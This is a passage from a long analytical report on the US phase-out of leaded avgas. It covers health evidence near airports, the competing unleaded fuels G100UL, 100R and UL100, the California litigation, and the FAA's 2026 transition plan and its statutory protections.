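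FAA (2023) accepted this duty and promised to begin writing rules, but added that 100LL should stay available for the aircraft that need it. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA allow time for the necessary technology to develop. In November 2026 Papaefstathiou wrote that the EPA had still not proposed a standard.

### No substitute, or no reason to find one?

According to the National Academies, aviation kept lead for technical reasons. Decades of research failed to produce an additive that could safely replace it in every piston aircraft, and tens of thousands of aircraft could not fly safely without leaded fuel. The history of car petrol fits this account. Newell and Rogers describe how refiners replaced the lost octane with more intensive refining and other additives. But cars needed far less octane than the most demanding aircraft engines do.

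In *The Long, Twisted And Slightly Ridiculous Story Of Avgas (Part 2)*, a video for the aviation news site AVweb, Bertorelli mostly blames the exemption, which let the industry keep using lead and so gave it little reason to stop. Papaefstathiou makes the same argument and points to unleaded fuel that was already on sale abroad. The Swedish company Hjelmco Oil introduced one unleaded avgas in 1981 and another, 91/96UL, in 1991. It has sold 91/96UL at about 70 Swedish airports, with a tax advantage over 100LL. In 1995 Lycoming approved 91/96UL for several engine families common in training aircraft, but nobody sold it in the United States.

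The technical explanation does not adequately explain the Swedish example. D'Acosta describes his company's 94-octane fuel as 100LL without the lead, and American refiners could have made a similar fuel for the less demanding engines at any time. Such a fuel could have cut lead by at most 30 percent, which at recent volumes would have added up to nearly 3,000 tonnes over three decades. The actual reduction would have been smaller, since many airports would not have bought a second tank.

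The claim that there was no substitute also depends on what counts as one. The official search was for a single fuel that every aircraft could use, because it would suit airports with one tank. Chris Pollitt, an engineering executive at Continental, told Popular Science that the fuel also had to match 100LL without any engine adjustments, and that this requirement was central to the stalemate. He thought the vast majority of engines could easily be adapted to a slightly different fuel. A search with looser requirements might have succeeded sooner, but some owners would have had to pay to modify their engines.

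The exemption does not explain why the most demanding engines still had no unleaded fuel after so much research. Banning lead in aviation fuel at the same time as in car fuel would have grounded the aircraft that burn most of the avgas, including many that people use for work. The exemption also did not keep unleaded 94-octane fuel off the market, since selling it was legal. Airports and refiners had no commercial reason to handle a second grade, but an order or a tax advantage could have given them a reason without a ban on lead.

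Some evidence suggests that pressure speeds up research. According to Smithsonian magazine, General Aviation Modifications began testing unleaded fuels on its own when the EPA started pushing for change. The company had about 50 employees, and the FAA approved its fuel, G100UL, for the whole piston fleet in 2022, 12 years after the EPA's second request for comment. A firm deadline in the 1970s or 1980s might have produced a 100-octane unleaded fuel much earlier, but one company's success is weak evidence of how long the chemistry would have taken then. The case for blaming the exemption is stronger for the aircraft that could have used 94-octane fuel all along.

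## What harm does leaded avgas do, and to whom?

The best-documented harm from leaded avgas is a small rise in the blood lead of young children who live near airports. Studies in North Carolina and California estimated the rise at roughly 0.2 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) for those living closest, when the children's average was between about 2 and 4 µg/dL. Lead impairs the developing brain, and nobody has found a safe level in the blood. Much of the harm from keeping the fuel on sale therefore falls on people who do not fly.

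### How the lead reaches people

An aircraft engine releases most of its lead as tiny particles of lead bromide. Exhaust particles from one aircraft averaged 13 nanometres across, with a 4-nanometre bead of lead bromide inside, according to the EPA. Lead particles in car exhaust were larger, and researchers have studied them more. The National Academies therefore called for research on whether the smaller particles from aircraft settle differently in the body.

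Aircraft emit about half of their lead in flight, and it spreads over a wide area. They emit the rest at or near the airport. Concentrations are highest where pilots stop to test their engines before take-off, and fall steeply with distance. When the EPA modelled some 13,000 airports, it found that lead in the air dropped below the federal limit within 50 metres of the worst spot, but at busier airports it could stay above the background level for 500 metres or more.

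People breathe in some of this lead and swallow some after it settles on soil, dust and food. Small children are especially exposed because they play on the ground and put their hands in their mouths. Crop-dusting planes fly only 8 to 12 feet above the plants, so their exhaust can settle on crops.

Lead does not break down, and wind can lift it back into the air long after it has settled. The EPA estimates that civilian aircraft have released about 113,000 tons of lead in the United States since 1930. That is little more than half of what refiners put in car petrol in a single year in the early 1970s, so much of the lead in the soil near an airport may have come from other sources. According to one study of three airports, aircraft were not the main source of lead in the soil there.

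### Why no safe level is known

Children's blood lead has fallen a long way since the 1970s, when it averaged more than 10 µg/dL in Colorado (The Colorado Sun, 2024). As levels fell, researchers could look for effects at lower doses, and they kept finding them. *A Geospatial Analysis of the Effects of Aviation Gasoline* (Miranda, Anthopolos and Hastings, 2011) cites evidence that levels as low as 2 µg/dL in early childhood can affect later school test scores. In 2013 the EPA reviewed the research and reported "no evidence of a threshold below which there are no harmful effects on cognition". Some of the damage may last into adulthood.

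This does not prove that an extra 0.2 µg/dL harms every child. The effect of such a small difference would not show in one child's test results, so researchers have to infer it from the pattern across many children with different blood lead levels. But they have no good reason to assume that the pattern stops just below the lowest levels they have studied.

The EPA's 2023 endangerment finding would probably stand even if every study of children near airports turned out to be flawed. For health evidence, the agency relied on its 2013 review and earlier ones going back to 1977, which cover lead from all sources. The clearest evidence that aircraft contribute to lead pollution is the agency's emissions inventory. Piston aircraft released an estimated 470 tons of lead in 2017, or 70 percent of the US total of 670 tons. Their share was 69 percent in 2020, when the pandemic reduced flying.

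The EPA's inventory may overstate lead emissions. It lists 470 short tons (about 430 tonnes), while recent fuel use implies about 320 tonnes. The EPA used flight data from 2014 and probably assumed a lead content close to the legal maximum.

The 70 percent is also a share of a small total, since airborne lead has fallen by 99 percent since 1980, according to the EPA. Aircraft's share rose from 59 percent in 2008 because emissions from other sources fell faster than those from aircraft. The figure also doesn't measure how much of people's lead exposure comes from aircraft. Calonge, Colorado's state medical officer, told The Colorado Sun that lead paint in older homes was still the state's biggest source of exposure.

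### Blood lead near airports

Miranda and colleagues compared blood tests taken between 1995 and 2003 from 125,197 children in six North Carolina counties with how far each child lived from an airport. They adjusted for the age of the home, the season, and the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Blood lead was 4.4 percent higher within 500 metres of an airport than elsewhere, and 2.1 percent higher within 1,500 metres. The average level was 3.88 µg/dL, so a 4.4 percent increase is about 0.17 µg/dL.

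Only 1,267 of the children lived within 500 metres, and the margin of error ran from less than 1 percent to about 8 percent. Before the adjustments the difference was about 9 percent, so roughly half of it reflected the homes and neighbourhoods near airports. If the adjustments captured poverty or old paint imperfectly, those factors may also explain some of the remaining half. The study also did not account for wind or the number of flights.

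A 2017 study by the economist Sammy Zahran and others covered more than a million children and 448 airports in Michigan, and took wind and traffic into account. Children within a kilometre of an airport were 25 percent more likely to have blood lead above 5 µg/dL than those more than 4 kilometres away, according to the review *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*. The difference fell to 9 percent at 2 to 3 kilometres, and beyond that it was too small to distinguish from chance.

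*Cardiovascular Mortality and Leaded Aviation Fuel* (Klemick et al., 2022) reports that blood lead in Michigan was also higher downwind of airports and in months with more piston-engine traffic. Old paint cannot easily explain this, because the age of housing does not vary with air traffic. Levels also dropped after the government grounded aircraft in September 2001, but this is weaker evidence because children's blood lead tends to fall in winter anyway, and the researchers had to separate the two effects.

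In *Leaded aviation gasoline exposure risk and child blood lead levels*, Zahran, Keyes and Lanphear (2023) analysed 14,804 blood samples from children aged five or under who lived within 1.5 miles of Reid-Hillview, a busy airport in Santa Clara County, California, between 2011 and 2020. Children within half a mile of the airport had about 0.23 µg/dL more lead in their blood than those farther out. Children to the east, who were mostly downwind, had 0.24 µg/dL more than those to the north. Each difference is about half the rise in blood lead among children in Flint, Michigan, at the height of the water crisis there.

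Traffic made the most difference close to the airport. From the quietest to the busiest periods, predicted blood lead rose by 0.92 µg/dL for children within half a mile and by 0.16 for those farther away. (Zahran and colleagues give 0.72 in their abstract, which seems to be the gap between the two groups' responses.) When the pandemic cut piston traffic by 34 to 44 percent in early 2020, blood lead was about 0.23 µg/dL lower. But the pandemic may also have changed how children spent their days and which of them got tested, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

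Zahran and colleagues also tested whether a former speedway southwest of the airport, where cars once burned leaded fuel, could explain the results, but living near the old track made no detectable difference. The study's other limits are that only 930 samples came from within half a mile of the airport, and that the researchers knew the age of the housing in each neighbourhood but not of each child's home. Reid-Hillview ranks 36th for lead emissions among more than 21,000 US airports, so the effect at most of the others is probably smaller.

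Zahran led two of these three studies, so they are less independent than they might appear. But Miranda's team found a similar pattern in another state, and the links with wind and traffic are hard to explain without aircraft. There is fairly strong evidence that the effect is real, but much weaker evidence for its exact size.

Less is known about adults. Klemick and colleagues found more deaths from heart disease among people aged 65 and over living near single-runway airports in North Carolina in years with more piston traffic. They found no such link near airports with several runways and did not measure blood lead, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

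### Why some monitoring finds almost nothing

State and local agencies monitored the air at 17 airports for at least a year, mostly in 2012 and 2013. The federal limit is 0.15 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), averaged over three months. Two California airports, San Carlos (0.33) and McClellan-Palomar (0.17), exceeded it. The other 15 complied, including Centennial Airport in Colorado, at 0.02. The EPA warns that the monitors were not always close to the engine-test areas, where concentrations peak.

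Sampling in 2023 in three Colorado towns near Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport found even less lead. *Colorado lead studies failed to detect measurable aviation pollution*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which opposes early bans on leaded fuel, reported no detectable lead in air or surface samples. AVweb's *Good-News Study On Airport Lead Exposure Kept Under Wraps* reported one measurable reading, below the EPA's danger thresholds. The towns did not publish the results, and pilots obtained them through freedom of information requests. At Reid-Hillview, a county study found soil lead below safety limits, according to AOPA's *County study found lead within limits in soil around Reid-Hillview*.

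These results conflict with the blood studies less than they seem to. A clean sample shows that lead was below the test's detection limit at that place and time. A blood study can detect a much smaller effect because it averages over thousands of children. At Reid-Hillview, two-month averages of lead in the air ranged from about 0.04 to 0.12 µg/m³, always below the level of the federal limit. Yet Zahran and colleagues estimated that children's blood lead was about 0.2 µg/dL higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

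Their main estimate is that each additional 1 µg/m³ in the air adds about 4 µg/dL to children's blood. If this holds in Colorado, Centennial's peak of 0.02 would add about

0.02 × 4 = 0.08 µg/dL

which is too little for any family to notice.

A study of blood tests from children near 12 Colorado airports found a difference of about this size. Average blood lead fell by 0.07 µg/dL with each mile from the airport. The researchers had to combine all the airports and age groups because so few children had been tested, according to AviationPros' *Kids Living Near Colorado Airports Have Slightly Elevated Levels of Lead*.

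Avgas may not account for all of this difference. The study compared children living up to five miles away, while the EPA's modelling suggests that lead from aircraft on the ground falls to background levels within about a kilometre. Aircraft spread some lead farther as they climb, but older housing or contaminated soil that the adjustments missed could also be responsible.

The Colorado samples are good evidence against the claim that whole towns near an airport are breathing dangerous amounts of lead, but the fuel may still raise the amount of lead in children's blood.

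### Who benefits and who is exposed

Leaded fuel mostly benefits aircraft owners, pilots and the people who depend on their flights. The EPA attributes 67 percent of general aviation flying hours to personal and recreational transport and less than 1 percent to medical transport. These figures are uncertain, because the EPA puts flight training at 8 percent, while the National Academies estimate 40 percent for certified piston aircraft. According to the National Academies, the aircraft that need high octane do a disproportionate share of non-recreational work, so owners who cannot switch fuels have a better case than the average owner for continuing to use leaded fuel.

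About four million Americans live within 500 metres of an airport that serves piston aircraft, and about 600 schools are that close, according to EPA estimates cited by Zahran and colleagues. Airport workers chose their jobs but probably had no say in which fuel they handle. The fuel's lead additive, TEL, can pass through the skin, and mechanics are also exposed to lead in used oil and on spark plugs. In one workplace study, airborne lead approached the short-term exposure limit while workers sandblasted spark plugs. Workers can also carry lead home to their children.

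It is hard to say how much TEL a worker can safely absorb. *Tetraethyllead and tetramethyllead* (2025), a German reassessment of workplace exposure values, found no new study reliable enough to base a value on.

In 2013 *Sunset for Leaded Aviation Gasoline?* reported that the EPA considered general aviation pilots and frequent flyers to be at the greatest risk of exposure. Unlike a child living beside the runway, they can weigh that risk against the value of flying.

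Klemick and colleagues cite an estimate that lead from avgas costs more than $1 billion a year in lost earnings because it lowers children's IQ. Americans used roughly 190 million gallons of avgas a year on average in the 2010s, so the loss is more than $5 a gallon. The estimate relies on air-quality models and general relationships between lead and IQ, without blood tests from children near airports, and could be well off. Even if the true cost is half that, delaying the phase-out by a year would cost other people about $500 million.

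An aircraft owner who asks for more time to switch fuels is therefore asking neighbours to accept more lead so that he can keep flying. The expense of switching is a weak reason, because he would save the money while they bear the harm. The request is more reasonable if the flights provide something the neighbours also need, or if the airport reduces their exposure in the meantime, for instance by moving engine tests away from homes.

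The case for delay also varies by place. In a remote village that relies on small aircraft for transport and medical care, most of the people who breathe the lead also need the flights. Near a busy city airport, many residents benefit little from the flights, and each gallon probably does more harm because more children live nearby.

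## Why has no unleaded fuel replaced 100LL yet?

No unleaded fuel yet has both FAA approval for nearly all piston aircraft and a specification that manufacturers and fuel sellers accept. G100UL has the approval, Swift Fuels' 100R has the specification, and a third fuel, UL100, is still in testing. Reports of damage, and doubts about mixing one unleaded fuel with another, give airports more reasons to wait.

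### The search for a drop-in fuel

The FAA's Technical Center in New Jersey was already looking for a replacement in the early 1990s. *Ongoing Research into High Octane Unleaded Avgas* (Ferrara and Atwood, 1993) describes its tests of octane-raising additives, its studies of fuel ageing and water contamination, and a survey of the materials in aircraft fuel systems.

The Coordinating Research Council, a non-profit body supported by the oil and car industries, then screened 279 experimental fuels between 2000 and 2007. *Research Results Unleaded High Octane Aviation Gasoline* (Wilkinson, 2010) compiles the results. The researchers started with alkylate, a high-octane refinery product, and added chemicals such as toluene, ethanol, a manganese compound, meta-toluidine (an amine) and ETBE (an ether made from ethanol). They measured the octane of 202 blends in the laboratory and ran another 77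 in full-size aircraft engines. In the engine tests, they gradually leaned the mixture and recorded the fuel flow at which detonation began. A better fuel let the engine run leaner before detonation.

Besides octane, Wilkinson's list of critical properties includes freezing point, energy content, storage stability, toxicity and the fuel's effect on other materials. For example, an additive that prevents detonation would still be unsuitable if it dissolved the aircraft's seals.

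In 2014 the FAA set up the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative (PAFI) to find and test a fuel for the whole fleet. After trying several chemistries, PAFI concluded that no unleaded fuel could meet both the 100LL specification and every engine's requirements. In July 2026 the FAA repeated that a drop-in replacement was not feasible.

The FAA's conclusion rules out an unleaded fuel that owners could start using without doing anything, but not one that every aircraft could burn. The 100LL specification requires lead, so an unleaded fuel fails it however well it performs. Synthetic jet fuel avoids this problem because, once blended, it meets the same specification as ordinary jet fuel. Even an ideal unleaded avgas would require a new placard by the filler cap, a supplement to the flight manual and a logbook entry for each aircraft. AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* adds that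 some aircraft, probably those with high-compression or turbocharged engines, may need new pistons, different ignition timing or even another engine.

### Three candidates

The table shows the three 100-octane fuels as of autumn 2026.

| | G100UL | 100R | UL100 (also UL100E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General Aviation Modifications, Inc. (GAMI) | Swift Fuels | LyondellBasell and VP Racing |
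| Composition | Proprietary formula | Contains ETBE | Contains ethers |
| Approval route | STC | STC; also seeking Fleet Authorization | Fleet Authorization |
| FAA approval | All spark-ignition airplane engines and nearly all airplanes, but not helicopters | More than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes | Expected in spring 2027 |
| Specification | GAMI's own; now seeking an ASTM one | ASTM production specification since September 2025 | ASTM test specification since late 2025 |
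| Supply | Four airports in summer 2026 | In use at several US flight schools; also supplied abroad | Test batches only |

*FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reported that Swift's list of approved models grew sharply in July 2026. But according to the FAA, these are the same aircraft that already had approval for Swift's 94-octane fuel. The expansion therefore does little for the aircraft that need 100 octane and burn most of the lead.

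Swift still has to show that 100R works in those aircraft. It joined PAFI in July, and the FAA will test the fuel in seven engines, mainly higher-compression Continentals and Lycomings (Ryan, 2026, *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center*). European regulators extended their approvals of 100R in October, but they were validating existing FAA approvals (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*), so their decisions do not show that the fuel works in those aircraft either.

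UL100 has been in full-scale FAA testing since the end of 2024. In July the FAA expected the tests to finish in autumn 2026, and LyondellBasell and VP Racing were aiming for an ASTM production specification at about the same time.

### Two ways to approve a fuel

To get an STC, the fuel's developer must show that each engine and aircraft on its list still meets the FAA's safety rules when burning the new fuel, but the fuel does not have to match the performance of 100LL. The FAA does not check whether the fuel is compatible with the trucks, hoses and storage tanks used to deliver it. The developer owns the test data, so an aircraft manufacturer can see them only if the developer agrees.

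Fleet Authorization resolves more of these questions but takes longer. In 2018, Congress ordered the FAA to create it. The FAA runs the tests under PAFI, with advice from manufacturers and fuel distributors. The tests cover detonation, engine wear, flight performance, and materials in the aircraft and the supply chain. The fuel must also have an ASTM production specification. The FAA expects to issue authorizations for 100R and UL100 in 2027, whereas GAMI received its first STC for G100UL in July 2021.

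The two routes also differ in who must agree on the specification, which sets out what the fuel must contain and how to check its quality. In ASTM's process, producers, distributors, manufacturers and other experts review the data and agree on a standard. An STC applicant may instead write its own specification, as GAMI did for G100UL, if the FAA finds that it gives equivalent control over the fuel's properties and quality.

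Many companies were not satisfied, although the regulator was. Piper Aircraft told a California court in 2025 that it could not judge G100UL's safety in its airplanes without an ASTM standard and technical information from GAMI. Alameda County Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025) describes similar complaints from other manufacturers and trade groups. Their concern is reasonable, given their legal exposure. But ASTM's consensus process also gives a say to companies that lose little if 100LL stays on sale, and it cannot guarantee a trouble-free fuel. The University of North Dakota reported valve problems with UL94, which already had an ASTM standard.

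### Approved but rarely sold

In summer 2026, about 3,200 US airports sold 100LL and four sold G100UL: two in California, one in Mississippi and one in Texas. Production does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Vitol, which began making G100UL in Louisiana in April 2024, told the California court that it could supply any fuel seller in the state at slightly above the price of 100LL. Total output has passed a million gallons, but the national fleet would use that much in about two days.

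The decision to sell a fuel usually rests with a fixed-base operator (FBO), a business that provides fuel and other services at an airport. An FBO takes a risk when it sells a fuel that engine and aircraft makers have not accepted. The FAA notes that most FBOs' liability insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an incident. Neither Lycoming nor Continental had approved G100UL for its engines by the time of the court case. In June 2024 Cirrus warned that using it might void warranties, according to a headline in EAGLE's *In the Press*. (EAGLE is the joint government and industry programme to eliminate leaded avgas by 2030.)

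These companies are partly waiting for each other. Diamond Aircraft, for example, will not approve a fuel until the engine makers have approved it and it has an ASTM specification. FBOs want the manufacturers' approval before they sell a fuel. Large refiners told the FAA that industry acceptance would be a major factor in their decision to produce an unleaded fuel, and new production can take more than two years to start.

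Papaefstathiou argues that institutions have replaced chemistry as the obstacle, because they protected their short-term interests and had no reason to plan decades ahead. The FAA's approval of G100UL supports the claim about chemistry as far as detonation is concerned, but it does not settle how the fuel affects paint, seals and tank linings over years of use.

An airport can also stock an unleaded fuel that hardly anyone buys. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded avgas over two years and just over 24 gallons of UL94. Some airplanes can't use UL94, as Walsh notes, but incompatible engines cannot explain sales that low. The industry estimates that aircraft able to use 94-octane fuel buy 30 percent of the country's avgas. At that share, they would have bought about 300,000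 gallons at Montgomery-Gibbs over the two years. The airport introduced UL94 only in November 2024, but even half that amount would be 150,000 gallons.

Price and paperwork probably explain much of the gap. According to the National Academies, UL94 cost an average of 68 cents a gallon more than 100LL in July 2024 at airports selling both, although some airports subsidised it. Many owners would also have to get an STC first. One reader commented below Walsh's article that the San Diego vendor had priced UL94 "not to sell". A pilot who can legally buy cheaper leaded fuel at the same airport gains little by switching, since most of the benefit goes to people who live nearby.

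### Damage reports and GAMI's replies

Nobody has established what caused the valve seat wear, or recession, in the University of North Dakota's engines running on UL94. The fuel's chemistry, how it burns and how pilots run the engine may all interact, so another fleet might not have the same trouble. The case is also limited evidence about the 100-octane candidates, which have different compositions.

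The complaints about G100UL mostly concern materials outside the engine. In June 2024 Cirrus issued a service advisory reporting that the sealant inside fuel tanks had degraded in contact with the fuel. Many aircraft store fuel directly in the wing structure, where failed sealant causes leaks. The FAA says that the fuel's chemistry and the preparation of the surface under the sealant may both contribute. GAMI and Cirrus have continued to investigate but have not established the cause.

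In December 2024 a California mechanic who had tested G100UL and 100LL reported that G100UL could damage paint in some circumstances. He also found that new O-rings made of nitrile, a common synthetic rubber, swelled beyond their certified limits after five or six days in G100UL. GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with silicone or fluoropolymer ones. That may solve the problem, but it makes switching fuels more expensive than just adding a placard and a logbook entry.

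Several pilots also gave the California court sworn accounts of leaks, stains and bubbling paint after they used G100UL. GAMI denied that its fuel caused these problems. Old aircraft often leak, and owners who had no trouble were less likely to give evidence, so these accounts cannot show how common the damage is. Still, the pilots described similar symptoms, and the mechanic's results could plausibly explain some of them.

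In something closer to a controlled comparison, AOPA flew a 1966 twin-engine Beechcraft Baron for 200 hours with G100UL supplying one engine and 100LL the other. AOPA's *California judge appears reluctant to force unleaded fuel* reports small leaks on both sides, with more on the G100UL side, but AOPA could not determine the cause. Using one aircraft removed differences in weather and flying hours. But the two wings' tanks may have aged differently over nearly 60 years, and a test of one airplane cannot separate that effect from the fuel's.

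In tests planned by the FAA, technicians will soak sealants, O-rings and pieces of fuel bladder in each unleaded fuel for 28 days and drip up to five gallons of it onto painted surfaces. They will compare the results with those from a 100LL rich in aromatics, a group of hydrocarbons that can swell rubber and soften paint. If that leaded fuel does similar damage, the case against G100UL will be much weaker. Otherwise, owners will need to know which parts to replace before 100LL is phased out.

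### Fuels that do not mix with each other

The developers of all three candidates have approval, or are seeking it, for their fuels to be mixed with 100LL in an aircraft's tank. Approval lets a pilot fill up with unleaded fuel at home and leaded elsewhere. In early 2025 GAMI said that G100UL could also be mixed with Swift's unleaded fuels in aircraft approved for both, but Swift advised against it. By July 2026, according to the FAA, no developer supported mixing its fuel with another unleaded one.

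If an airplane leaves home with full tanks of G100UL and lands with them half empty at an airport that sells only 100R, the pilot cannot top up without making a blend that the fuels' developers do not support. For now, the pilot can usually buy 100LL instead, but adding 100R at the next stop would still mix the two unleaded fuels. Once 100LL is gone, the pilot would have to plan each trip around airports that sell the right fuel, or drain the tanks.

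An airport with one tank would therefore want the same fuel as its neighbours, because visitors would arrive with that fuel on board. Different regions could settle on different fuels. The market could also divide by engine type, with owners of aircraft with demanding engines buying a high-performance fuel and everyone else buying a cheaper one. Airports with one tank would then have to turn away some customers.

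Keeping the fuels apart would depend heavily on the people at the pump. All grades of avgas use the same nozzles, so a nozzle for the wrong fuel still fits. Dyes help, but G100UL can range from yellow-green to blue-green, so it may be hard to tell from 100R, which is green.

The uncertainty also discourages early buyers. If an airport chose a fuel that later lost out to another, it would have to clean its tank and switch, and its customers might have to alter their aircraft twice. Waiting makes sense for each airport, but it leaves producers with little demand. The FAA plans to test half-and-half blends of the unleaded fuels before it updates its transition plan in late 2027. If the blends prove safe, airports could choose different fuels without stranding visiting aircraft, and they would have much less reason to wait.

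### The California case

In 2011 the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, tried to end the wait by suing FBOs and fuel distributors under a California law on exposure to toxic chemicals. A 2014 settlement required them to sell the lowest-lead avgas that was both approved for aviation and "commercially available". The settlement counted a fuel as commercially available if the seller could get it consistently, in sufficient quantity, and at prices and on terms that would meet its customers' demands.

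In January 2025 the Center asked the court to make 17 of the companies sell G100UL. It argued that the fuel had FAA approval and was already on sale in the state. It also asked the judge to cut the maximum lead content from 0.56 to 0.013 grams per litre, which would have stopped the companies selling 100LL.

Judge Somnath Raj Chatterjee denied the G100UL motion. In a tentative ruling in March, he accepted that the fuel was commercially available but said that it was not "commercially feasible" (General Aviation News, *Efforts to stop 100LL sales in California thwarted*, 2025). But in his final order of 30 May, he held that it was not commercially available because it had no ASTM specification (Wood, *Court claims GA still doesn't have a commercially available unleaded avgas*, 2025). He also required a fuel that all gasoline-powered aircraft could use and a "general consensus" that it was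 safe (AVweb, *Judge Denies G100UL Motion*).

The Center asked whether an FBO could buy enough of the fuel to offer its customers, while the companies asked whether those customers could and would use it. The second question matters more at an airport with one tank, where selling G100UL would mean removing 100LL. G100UL was not approved for helicopters, and California uses piston helicopters for policing and emergencies. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association estimated that about 17 percent of general aviation aircraft lacked approval, counting helicopters, light-sport and experimental aircraft. GAMI's estimate was less than 3 percent of the fleet. Much of the difference concerns experimental aircraft, and the FAA's rules support GAMI's lower figure there because they let owners of these aircraft decide which fuel is suitable.

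The argument is much weaker for airports with a spare tank. Reid-Hillview has four tanks, and an FBO with two could sell both G100UL and 100LL. An order limited to such airports would have put more unleaded fuel on the market and produced more evidence about its safety. But the Center asked for a lower lead limit, which would have removed 100LL everywhere the companies operated.

Requiring a general consensus also gives the industry considerable power over when its own obligation begins. If manufacturers withhold acceptance, the fuel remains legally unavailable even if a supplier offers to deliver it. GAMI is seeking an ASTM specification, which may eventually remove one of the judge's objections, but a requirement that all aircraft be able to use the fuel would be hard for any fuel to meet.

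Congress set a somewhat easier test in 2024. An airport that has taken federal money may stop selling 100LL before the end of 2030 if it sells an unleaded fuel that the FAA has authorised for "nearly all" piston aircraft and engine models. The fuel must also meet an industry consensus standard or another standard the FAA considers appropriate. G100UL might pass without an ASTM specification if the FAA accepted GAMI's own.

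Neither test specifies how widely a fuel must be sold before the whole country can give up 100LL. Ryan (2026) notes in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the FAA has not said how much production, how many airports or what geographic coverage would be enough. Without those figures, a producer cannot tell how much capacity to build, and opponents of a phase-out can keep arguing that the substitute is not yet available.

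## How does the current phase-out treat aircraft that cannot switch?

The American phase-out of leaded avgas keeps 100LL available to everyone while the FAA and the industry prepare a substitute, with a target of 2030 for most of the country and 2032 for Alaska. It exempts no individual aircraft. Owners who cannot switch get more time, but they are not guaranteed a usable fuel by then or money to modify an engine.

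### Four phases and a soft deadline

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 required the FAA to write a transition plan. The first version, which the agency published in July 2026, has four phases.

| Phase | What should happen | Target end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The FAA finishes approving the 100-octane unleaded fuels and compares them | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | Airports that can handle two fuels sell unleaded alongside 100LL | Mid-to-late 2028 |
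| 3 | All airports outside Alaska switch | End of 2030 |
| 4 | Alaska switches | End of 2032 |

The last two phases have target dates but no detailed schedule (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). The FAA intends to include one in a second version of the plan, due in late 2027. By then it hopes to know whether the fuels can be mixed and what changes each aircraft needs.

Phase 3 leaves little room for delay. Fuel suppliers must decide what to sell, then airports announce their choice, then owners alter their aircraft, and only then can airports stop selling 100LL. Starting production of a new fuel can take more than two years, so a refiner that waited for the results of Phase 2 might have nothing to sell until late 2030. The supply chain outside Alaska holds enough 100LL for 9 to 18 months. To use up that stock by the deadline, refiners would have to start winding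 down production between mid-2029 and spring 2030.

Chris Rocheleau, then the FAA's deputy administrator, called the timing "aggressive" at an air show a week before the plan came out. *FAA Deputy Administrator Visits AirVenture* (Cisneros, 2026) reports that he promised not to set "an arbitrary date" without making sure the fuel was safe. AIN's *FAA's Rocheleau Admits Unleaded Fuel Timeline May Slip* (2026) quotes him saying that a new roadmap would "reset" expectations. The plan kept both target dates, but nine trade associations endorsed it in a joint letter that mentioned neither.

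Federal law does not yet ban leaded avgas after 2030. The Act requires the FAA to "facilitate" its elimination by then "without adversely affecting" the safe and efficient operation of the fleet, but does not specify which aim takes priority if they conflict. A ban would need a new fuel regulation, which the FAA must write because of the EPA's 2023 endangerment finding. The FAA expects to start writing it during Phase 2. If it hasn't finished by the end of 2030, most airports will be free to keep selling 100LL. So if the substitutes are late, the phase-out will probably be late too, which would let aircraft that cannot switch keep flying but expose people near airports to lead for longer.

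### Keeping leaded fuel on sale

Section 770 of the Act is the main protection for aircraft that cannot switch. It forbids airport owners and operators to restrict or prohibit the sale of 100LL if the fuel was available at their airport at any time in 2022. Pilots must also remain free to fuel their own aircraft with it. The rule applies to airports that accept federal development grants, according to the FAA's *Questions/Answers on Grant Assurance 40* (2025), and an airport that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

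The protection expires on 31 December 2030. It can end sooner at a particular airport if someone there starts selling an unleaded fuel that passes two tests:

- The FAA has authorised the fuel to replace 100LL in "nearly all piston-engine aircraft and engine models".
- The fuel meets an industry consensus standard, or another standard that the FAA considers appropriate for its safe use, production and distribution.

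According to AOPA, the FAA's position in May 2025 was that no unleaded fuel met these criteria. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), which several organisations signed, objected that approved alternatives already exist for nearly all piston aircraft. This objection is somewhat persuasive for G100UL, provided the FAA accepts GAMI's own specification.

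The words "nearly all" can leave some aircraft unprotected. If an airport begins selling a qualifying fuel that suits every aircraft based there except one helicopter, it may stop selling 100LL, and the helicopter's owner has no further claim under Section 770. FAA (2026), the press release that accompanied the plan, described a stronger guarantee, under which airports must offer 100LL until "fleet-wide" alternatives are "widely and locally accessible". Under the Act, an airport's duty ends once one qualifying fuel is available there.

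Section 770 may also fail to protect the supply of leaded fuel from commercial decisions. It applies to the airport's owner or operator, but a separate business, the fixed-base operator (FBO), often sells the fuel. It is unclear whether anyone would be breaking the rule if an FBO decided on its own to fill its only tank with unleaded fuel.

The rule protects every buyer of 100LL, including those who don't need it, such as a flight school whose trainers would run well on 94-octane fuel. An airport with two tanks could cut lead emissions without grounding any aircraft by selling 100LL only for those that need it, but Section 770 seems to prohibit this because it would restrict the fuel's sale.

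### Alaska's two extra years

Section 771 of the Act bars the FAA and the EPA from restricting 100LL in Alaska until the end of 2032. They may act earlier only if the FAA finds that a suitable unleaded fuel is "widely commercially available at airports throughout the State", and then only after six months. Elsewhere in the country, a single airport with a qualifying fuel could end the protection for its own customers, but it could not do so in Alaska.

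The case for treating Alaska differently is strong. Many remote communities depend on piston aircraft for transport, medical services and essential supplies, and the FAA considers these flights to have no alternative. Alaska has no refinery that makes avgas, and bulk fuel typically arrives in one delivery a year. In summer, barges carry it on to remote places, where it may be stored for a year or longer (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas*). Owners would normally have their aircraft altered in winter, when they fly less, but the state has few repair shops.

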